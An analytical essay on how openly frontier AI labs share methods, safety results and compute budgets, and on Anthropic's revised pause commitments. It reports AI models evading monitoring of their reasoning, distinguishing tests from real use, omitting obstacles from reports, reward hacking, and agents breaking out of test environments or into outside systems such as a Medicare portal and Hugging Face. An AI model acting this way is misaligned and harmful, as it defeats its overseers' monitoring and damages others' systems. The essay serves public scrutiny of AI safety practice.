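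DeepMind is most open about science. Sherwood News reported that more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2. Predicting proteins helps biologists and reveals little about how to train Gemini, so DeepMind can share this work with little competitive risk. DeepMind still has a large science team, but Fortune (2026) describes a sense that science is less of a priority than it was just before ChatGPT. By July 2026 the lab had moved most of the original AlphaFold2 authors to other work, including Gemini, enzyme design and nuclear fusion.

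Anthropic publishes research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but few of its training methods. This fits the policy it described in 2023, and unlike OpenAI, it never built its reputation on a promise to share everything. Anthropic accepts that some of its safety research also helps competitors make better products, though publishing how it trains Claude would help them more.

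OpenAI has moved furthest from its original promise. It has released some open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and in October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check the proofs, and some may turn out to be valuable. But the manuscripts reveal much more about what the model can do than about how OpenAI built it, and they also advertise it to customers and investors. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI described how GPT-2 worked but held back the model because of what people might do with its output.

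### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A lab can keep a method secret for both safety and commercial reasons. If the method would help a careless competitor build something dangerous, hiding it may make the world safer even if the lab only wanted to protect its sales. The motive matters because it helps predict what the lab will do when safety and profit conflict.

The details that labs withhold differ in who could use them. A terrorist would learn almost nothing from GPT-4's carbon footprint, which Kahn lists among the things OpenAI kept secret, but a rival could use it to estimate how much electricity, and therefore compute, the training used. Details of the training method are more ambiguous, because they could help both a rival and a government with dangerous plans.

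The conditions under which a lab ends its secrecy are also evidence of its motive. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after studying its misuse for nine months, as a lab concerned about safety should. A fixed delay of six months fits a commercial motive better, because a dangerous technique doesn't normally become safe in that time, but a lab has had time to use it in a product. Security flaws are an exception, since someone can fix them within six months.

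A lab with a real safety concern can also share information privately. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, giving partners access to versions it hadn't yet released. In the GPT-4 report, it said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on whether to publish them. These parties could check a lab's safety argument without giving its methods to a competitor. If a lab won't show its methods even to independent experts bound by confidentiality, the public has to take that argument on trust.

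By these standards, GPT-2 is the most convincing case of secrecy for safety, though not a pure one, because OpenAI created an arm to raise money from investors only a month after first announcing the model. Google's 2023 rule and DeepMind's embargo look mainly commercial, and Hassabis has more or less said so. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge from outside.

### Whether secrecy kept anyone ahead

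OpenAI revealed very little about GPT-4 but still lost its lead. By late 2025, Nolan reported, Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed its rivals' models and OpenAI had declared an internal emergency. Google had lost its own lead by August 2026, when its strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Engineers at DeepMind mostly blamed a failure to prioritise coding, which no publication policy could have fixed.

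Secrecy may still have slowed competitors. Nobody knows how quickly Google would have matched GPT-4 if OpenAI had published its full methods for building the model, and even a few months' lead can bring in many customers. Open-weight models have also narrowed the gap with closed ones, but some of that progress came from DeepSeek and other open-weight developers publishing much of what they learn, rather than from uncovering the leading labs' secrets.

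People in the industry disagree about whether secrecy slows progress. Staff at the top labs tend to tell Albergotti that it makes no difference, because researchers change jobs so often that their employers might as well publish. Hassabis thinks the decline in sharing has slowed the whole field, and that this "may be a good thing" because society needs time to prepare. If he is right, secrecy adopted for commercial reasons has improved safety by slowing everyone, including the labs that wanted to get ahead.

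The staff have a point that embargoes can't stop researchers from taking what they know to a new employer. Google once paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). He went on to help lead Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026, taking what he had learned with him.

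## Publishing safety information: what the labs disclose about their models

The labs that stopped publishing their training methods still publish long reports on how their models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, is dated the day the company began releasing the model. It covers how Astra responds to dangerous requests, how easily users can trick it into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking), how often it makes things up, and whether it obeys restrictions. It also has a long chapter on monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The assessment of the most dangerous capabilities begins only on page 71.

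OpenAI's card for Astra has about one page on data and training, compared with about 23 on alignment and 28 on monitorability. Competitors can learn a lot from the card about what Astra does but almost nothing about how to build it, so publishing it harms OpenAI's competitive position much less than publishing a training method would.

Cards can also help sell a model. A bank that wants AI to read customers' emails needs to know how often an attacker could hijack the model with instructions hidden in a message. Regulators can see which dangers the lab tested for. Both still have to rely heavily on the lab's word, because the lab chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote the report.

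### Testing time, bad results and lawsuits

Testing can delay a launch. SecureBio, an outside group that checks whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, gives unusually precise dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to the model on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio got access.

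Three weeks can be expensive. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue of about $68 billion a year by 5%. A three-week delay would then cost

$68 billion × 5% × 3/52 ≈ $200 million

The real cost of testing is usually lower, because the lab can prepare other parts of the launch in the meantime.

In this case the testing also improved the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio an early variant with its separate biological filters switched off, which let SecureBio test whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. On one set of tests it rarely refused, unlike earlier pre-release models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the set. The versions with full safeguards had already been refusing these requests, so the public was probably never exposed to the weakness. Without the testing, though, OpenAI might have launched the model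 with one layer of protection missing.

Publishing safety information can also hurt a lab by revealing bad results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes several from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In some tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of distinguishing tests from real use and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi praised OpenAI for reporting some of the problems plainly, but thought it had no plan to fix the monitoring problem.

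The finding about omitted obstacles is especially awkward because, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was unhappy with how that model reported its work to users. The card shows that OpenAI then released a successor, GPT-6.2, with a weakness in the same area. Without the card, outsiders wouldn't have known to ask whether GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, though they still can't tell.

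These admissions don't seem to have hurt the launch much. Bloomberg's report that day mentioned the safety scrutiny of AI companies but none of these findings, and gave more space to the model's spreadsheets and its benchmark win over Anthropic. One news report is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lab can publish fairly bad results in a long technical document without many customers noticing.

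A published result can also be used against a lab in court. If a lab reports that a model sometimes encourages self-harm and then releases it anyway, a bereaved family's lawyers can use the report to show that the lab knew. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fear of lawsuits helps explain why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. It also notes that OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic about its products' effects on users' mental health, so this fear doesn't always stop companies from disclosing risks. Warning people about a danger can sometimes protect a company too, as with the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus.

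### How the transparency index works

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four concern what went into a model, such as data, labour and chips; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company handles problems after release. Two researchers score each answer independently, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies can then correct or add to the information, and their changes raised the average score by almost 10 points.

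Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of how safe their models are. Publishing a bad test result earns the same point as publishing a good one, and a question about water use counts as much as one about dangerous capabilities.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025 (the researchers also give it as 40), not far above the 37 of 2023. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The last two columns below add up the points in the relevant categories:

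| Company | Total out of 100 | Training data and compute, out of 26 | Risks, safeguards and monitoring, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 26 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 11 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 12 |
| Average of 13 companies | 41 | 7 | 6 |

OpenAI has the lowest total of the three labs but the most points for safety information. Its total is low largely because it keeps its data and computing secret, so the total understates how open it is about dangers. Google has a higher total than OpenAI but only half as many points for safety information.

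No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model that has already seen a test may do better on it than it would in real use. None released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of safeguards, and none gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Only IBM and a smaller company, Writer, disclosed what their models had cost to build.

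### What the fall in scores means

The index became harder between the two editions, so a company could have published the same information in both years and lost points. The researchers kept nine questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter.

They also scored different companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney as newcomers. These four averaged about 22 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

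Comparisons between companies in the same year are safer. OpenAI faced the same new questions as Anthropic and Google but lost more than twice as many points as either. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to second-last. Anthropic didn't submit a report in 2025, so the researchers gathered its public information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports generally score much higher, so the scores may underestimate Anthropic's lead over the other two labs.

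The 2025 scores are also becoming outdated, because they cover Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which the labs have since replaced with much more capable models.

### Why the frontier labs score near the middle

Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. All five ranked near the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one. They found no evidence that the companies coordinate their disclosures through the forum. Large companies are more guarded than small ones about how they build models, but they have more staff to write the acceptable use and privacy policies that earn points elsewhere in the scoring.

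Wan and colleagues see the huge gap between IBM and the lowest scorers as evidence that secrecy is largely a choice. That seems right, but IBM had much less to lose by disclosing than a frontier lab would. IBM sells mainly to businesses that want to know what is in a model before they build on it. It estimated that one of its Granite models had cost $10 million to build, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model, so its training details would do little to help Google or OpenAI overtake a rival. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything the index covers, but not that a frontier lab could do so without losing some of its lead.

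But competition is a poor excuse for many of the other missing points. For example, Google didn't name the outside groups it hired to test its models for risks, and a rival would have learned nothing useful from those names about how to train Gemini.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

A newer comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), judges the quality of companies' safety practices as well as what they disclose. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators:

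| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

All three labs got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling extremely capable AI. We would expect this if disclosure is one of the easier things a lab can do for safety, since a lab can describe a danger accurately long before it knows how to prevent it.

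But only two of the ten indicators behind the information-sharing grade are about risks and incidents. Five are about taking part in voluntary schemes, signing a public statement or answering the institute's own survey. The experts can weight the indicators as they like, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out what separates a B+ from a B-.

Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the framework didn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, which outsiders can examine directly, so its objection is reasonable for some kinds of information. The company also didn't answer the survey.

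### Late cards, missing cards and outside tests

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

Both explanations let the company decide when it had to publish. OpenAI's was better, because a model no more capable than existing ones probably adds less danger, although readers would have needed test results to confirm that. Google's explanation didn't help people already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Wan and colleagues scored Google on Gemini 2.5, they didn't give it the point for testing risks before release and publishing the results at the same time as the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both got that point.

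OpenAI now also publishes cards for smaller changes, such as the update to two existing models covered in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The GPT-6.2 card came out on the same day as the model and has a public change log, where OpenAI can record later corrections.

Even a card published on launch day can be late for some purposes, because a lab's own staff often use a model before the public does. During that time, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) could damage the company's systems or someone else's. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before a model goes into wide internal use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a short chapter on internal use, but outsiders could not read it until the public release began.

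The three labs also differ in how much they disclose about outside testing. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI named the outside groups they hired to assess risks, while Google did not. By summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The GPT-6 Astra card, for instance, has sections on alignment tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Anthropic for testing whether models could deceive people or do AI research by themselves. The differences were small enough that all three labs got the same grade, a C+.

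Most public information on model safety still comes from the developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The start-up Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December 2026, and it compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting hidden instructions. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time.

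A lab could make itself look excellent or terrible by publishing only one of these results, so outsiders need to know which tests it left out. They also need to know who runs the independent tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Kolter's two roles don't make OpenAI's good result wrong, but it would be more convincing if a tester with no ties to OpenAI repeated it.

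### How quickly labs report incidents

Reporting incidents is a harder test of a lab's openness than publishing system cards. A lab can choose when to publish a system card and release it alongside good news about a new product. An incident can happen at any time, and reporting it may reveal that the lab's safeguards failed on somebody else's computers.

In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out. European law, which didn't govern this case, normally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator.

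A lab has some good reasons to wait before reporting an incident. It may need to read long records of what an agent did, and a false alarm would waste other people's time. But it can send a short warning first and the details later, as SecureBio did when it gave OpenAI preliminary findings after four days and a full report two weeks later. The owner of an affected system benefits most from the early warning, because the owner can then close the security gap and look for other intruders.

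The lab can reasonably inform the public later than the owner, since announcing the weakness before the owner has fixed it could help attackers. When the lab publishes an account, it should explain what the agent did and for how long, which safeguards failed, and what has changed since. It can do this without giving instructions that would let someone repeat the attack.

Counting reported incidents is a bad way to compare labs. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed other companies' platforms. A lab that reports nothing may have safer models, or it may be watching them less carefully. If critics treat every report as proof of recklessness, they give labs a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

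The time between discovery and warning would be a fairer measure, but in the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues ask whether companies disclose major security incidents and misuse, not how long they take. Outsiders often don't know when a lab discovered a problem unless the lab tells them.

Auditors with access to a lab's internal records could check this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. For incidents, the auditors would need to see records of internal tests as well as of released products, because some incidents so far have involved models that no customer was using yet.

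## How much computing power and staff safety work receives

Publishing a bad test result embarrasses a lab, but giving chips to safety researchers leaves it fewer for experiments that could improve its next model. Budgets are therefore a stronger test of a lab's priorities than reports. The labs disclose little about how they divide their budgets, and the best-known promise any of them has made about this went badly.

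### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

This was less than a promise of a fifth of the company's computing power, because it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that came to 100 units a year, and this research received 20 of them every year. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, so after three years:

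total compute = 100 × 4³ = 6,400 units

share for the problem = 20 ÷ 6,400 ≈ 0.3%

OpenAI could have kept its promise and still been using only a tiny share of its compute for safety work by the summer of 2026. In the first year, though, 20 units would have been a lot of compute for one area of research.

The wording also left open how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody had explained this to the team. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

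About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

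These sources were all anonymous, and none gave a figure for the compute the team received. But they agreed with each other, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It might have argued that it would provide most of the compute later, or that other teams' work counted towards the 20%, since it had said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute.

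Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the November 2023 board crisis, in which Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, OpenAI's leaders were already turning down safety requests in ordinary budget decisions before the dispute over Altman.

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team ten months after forming it. It moved the team's roughly 25 members to other work. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the board crisis, so the team made up roughly 3% of its staff.

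### What OpenAI does now

After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing and put less emphasis on theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. The company's current arrangements mostly follow that plan. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before it reaches customers. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may oversee them.

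Reviews like these can hold back a dangerous model, but they don't guarantee safety researchers any compute. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replaced its 20% promise.

A different 20% figure appeared in August 2026, when Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. The headline instead suggests that AI companies now devote 20% of their resources to alignment. Detectors that use little compute check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to AI agents to investigate. If 30% of OpenAI's compute went to running monitored models, the monitoring would need the equivalent of another 6%.

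A lab could therefore spend as much compute on monitoring its models as on safety research. Monitoring may well prevent serious damage, but it does much less to help researchers learn how to build models that need less of it.

### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Of the three labs, only Anthropic appears to have published the share of its research compute that goes to safety, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research in a sample week from 13 to 20 July, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

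Safety here includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic calls its 6% estimate conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. An experiment that made Claude both more truthful and more useful might therefore not count toward the 6%.

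Compute is also a poor measure of some safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some of this research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Ten people looking for flaws in a safety argument might use almost no compute, while one large training run can occupy a whole data centre. A lab that gave 6% of its compute to safety could therefore have a much larger share of its researchers working on it.

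The 6% can be turned into a rough amount of money. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and all of that was research compute, safety received

$5.93 billion × 6% ≈ $360 million

in six months, or about 4% of Anthropic's total compute bill. That is a large budget for a research field, though a much smaller share than OpenAI had promised at the start of its Superalignment project. Doubling it would have cost another $360 million, roughly 1% of six months' revenue at the rate Anthropic reached in the third quarter. The harder part would be giving up the experiments that would otherwise have used those chips.

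Anthropic's investors have been told less. (The draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gave no amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.)

### What the 12% measures

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, which press accounts describe differently. Soni, Mint, Business Today and Infobae present it as the share of compute for AI-run research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research accounted for 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* says that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

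The first reading is almost certainly right, because four accounts give it and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are shares for safety. But the word "monitoring" is misleading because the category included research.

On this reading, safety gets a smaller share of the research that people lead. If AI-driven research uses a fraction x of the compute and safety's share of the rest is h, then

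6% = 12% × x + h × (1 − x)

If AI-driven research used a quarter of the compute, h would be 4%. The equation implies that AI-driven research used no more than about half of the compute, because h would otherwise be negative. Anthropic's largest training runs might explain the difference, if the company counts them as human-led capability work. Safety researchers may also have been quicker to hand experiments to agents.

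### Why one week isn't a trend

A safety team's share of a lab's compute can change a lot from week to week even if the team's own use stays the same. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute every week and everything else uses 94. If a big training run ends and everything else falls to 54 units, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%. It falls again when the next run starts.

The sample week in July 2026 ended the day before OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own systems and found that its agents had broken out of a test environment too. It may have devoted more resources to safety afterwards than in the week it measured.

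Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor them. A year of weekly figures, calculated the same way, would show whether safety work was keeping up with the rest of the company's research.

### How safety can get more money and a smaller share

A lab can truthfully say that it has greatly increased its safety spending while giving safety a lower priority. In this invented example, total research compute triples every year and safety compute doubles:

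| Year | All research compute | Safety compute | Everything else | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million | 10% |
| 2 | $300 million | $20 million | $280 million | 6.7% |
| 3 | $900 million | $40 million | $860 million | 4.4% |
| 4 | $2.7 billion | $80 million | $2.62 billion | 3.0% |

After three years of growth, the safety team has eight times as much compute as it had at the start, but its share of the lab's total has fallen by more than two-thirds. To keep the team's share at 10%, the lab would have had to spend $270 million on safety in the fourth year.

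Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on what the safety researchers need. A team studying a model of a fixed size can run eight times as many experiments with eight times the compute. But if each new model is harder to understand and brings new dangers, the team has more to do. Capability researchers with 29 times their original budget may then produce models faster than the safety team can study them. The share is also better evidence of a lab's priorities, because almost every budget at a fast-growing company goes up.

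### Counting people

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, documented workweeks in its Safety and Alignment area rose by 77% between January and September 2026. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area. New staff and researchers who moved from other work both contributed, and growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI didn't say how many workweeks there were or what share of the total they made up. Zeki Data's figures put the growth of OpenAI's research and engineering staff at 97% a year, or about 57% in eight months. At that pace, as a rough guess, safety's share would have risen by about an eighth, for instance from 10% to 11.3%, which is a much smaller increase than 77%.

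Headcount is also becoming a worse measure as AI agents do more of the research. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Two teams of ten people could therefore be able to do very different amounts of research. A lab that wanted to be clear about its priorities would publish both staff numbers and compute, including the compute its agents use.

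Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published comparable figures for how much computing power or staff its safety work receives. Without knowing how many chips the lab has, outsiders could do little more than guess.

### Counting papers

Outsiders can at least count what the labs publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Finke had an AI model, Gemini Flash 3, estimate from each title alone the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then estimated how safety's share of each lab's publications had changed over time.

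Contrary to the labs' reputations, safety's share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic. Finke thought Anthropic might have begun to write more about products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, without doing less safety research. The uncertainty ranges for the three labs also overlapped or nearly did.

Some of the apparent fall at Anthropic may come from missing data. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched. Finke agreed to add them in a later version. The comparison with DeepMind is also weak, because a paper in an index and a post on a company's front page represent different amounts of work. DeepMind also publishes many science papers, which lower safety's share of its total.

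A more basic objection to counting papers is that labs publish much of their safety research but very little of what makes their frontier models more capable. Suppose a lab has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 safety papers and 12 capability papers. Safety then accounts for 40% of its papers but only 10% of its projects. If the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only 4 capability papers alongside the same 8 safety papers, safety's share of its papers rises to 67% with no increase in safety work.

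Finke had expected labs to publish successful capability research eventually, perhaps after six months. The commenter who raised the objection replied that frontier labs rarely share it at all, and the labs' secrecy about training methods supports that claim. Papers can show what safety researchers are working on, but they are almost useless for estimating how a lab divides its resources.

### Deciding what counts as safety

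Even a lab that opened its accounts would have to decide which work to call safety. Some safety research also improves products, and a lab under pressure to report a higher share of safety work could relabel projects without changing them. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to resist such relabeling. The definition counts some harmless work as capability research to avoid letting real capability research pass as safety, and it mostly ignores activities that use little compute. Anthropic's rule for work that helps safety and capabilities equally is similarly cautious, though its staff still have to judge what "equally" means.

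A lab can also truthfully report different figures for safety's share of its compute, depending on which total it uses and what it counts as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a lab that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that block misuse. If all the other research is about safety, it makes up 4% of the lab's total compute and about 6% of its research compute. Counting the classifiers as safety work raises safety's share of total compute to 8%.

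*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for capability research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing the work the company claims, and that the company has no other chips. Otherwise, a lab could report a large safety share in one data centre while running its largest capability experiments in another.

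## Promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

Auditors who can see how a lab uses its chips can't make it stop using them, so the public has relied mostly on the labs' own promises to pause. Anthropic made the best-known promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. Outsiders can now compare those pauses with what the labs had promised.

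### How a pause commitment works

A lab that makes a pause commitment promises to halt if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, called a threshold, before the safeguards in the lab's safety framework are ready. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon. The safeguards for this threshold include filters that block dangerous requests and security that stops thieves from copying the model.

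People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can all support a promise to pause, because it restricts labs little until a model gets near the threshold. It also gives engineers a deadline, since unfinished safeguards would delay the next model.

Testing is the weak point of a promise to pause, because the lab normally decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Crossing one means expensive safeguards or a halt, so the lab has a reason to find that the model hasn't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund list this perverse incentive among the reasons Anthropic gave for changing its policy.

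Tests can also be wrong without anyone cheating. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says a review of the policy's first year found that one round of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is, though Anthropic considered the risk of a large error low.

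### The promise of 2023 and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first company to adopt a safety framework of this type, and 11 others have since followed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as a public promise that the company would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

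The policy always had an exception for the conduct of rivals. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

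Williams and Freund conclude that after this change all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and they think Anthropic gave people the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds, for AI that could fully do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. If a model crossed it, the company would have to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

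The timing looks bad because Anthropic changed the rule just when it might have begun to apply. In Anthropic's defence, the old rule required a written case, not an automatic halt, and the company still published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains a general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the total danger depends on what every developer does, so if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

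This argument is strongest for dangers that rivals would create anyway. If three companies sell models that can help make a weapon, withdrawing one model may not protect many people. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from a model the lab is still training. If Anthropic's agents might break out of a test environment and attack a hospital, stopping them protects the hospital from those agents whatever OpenAI is doing.

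The new policy divides Anthropic's plans into things it will do regardless of its competitors and things it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises on its own account to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It moved stronger security, good enough to stop a well-resourced government from stealing its models, into the recommendations. The policy still commits Anthropic to delays in some circumstances, which an appendix lists:

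| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument for its own | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
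| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Any other situation, such as a close race with a careless competitor | No commitment to delay |

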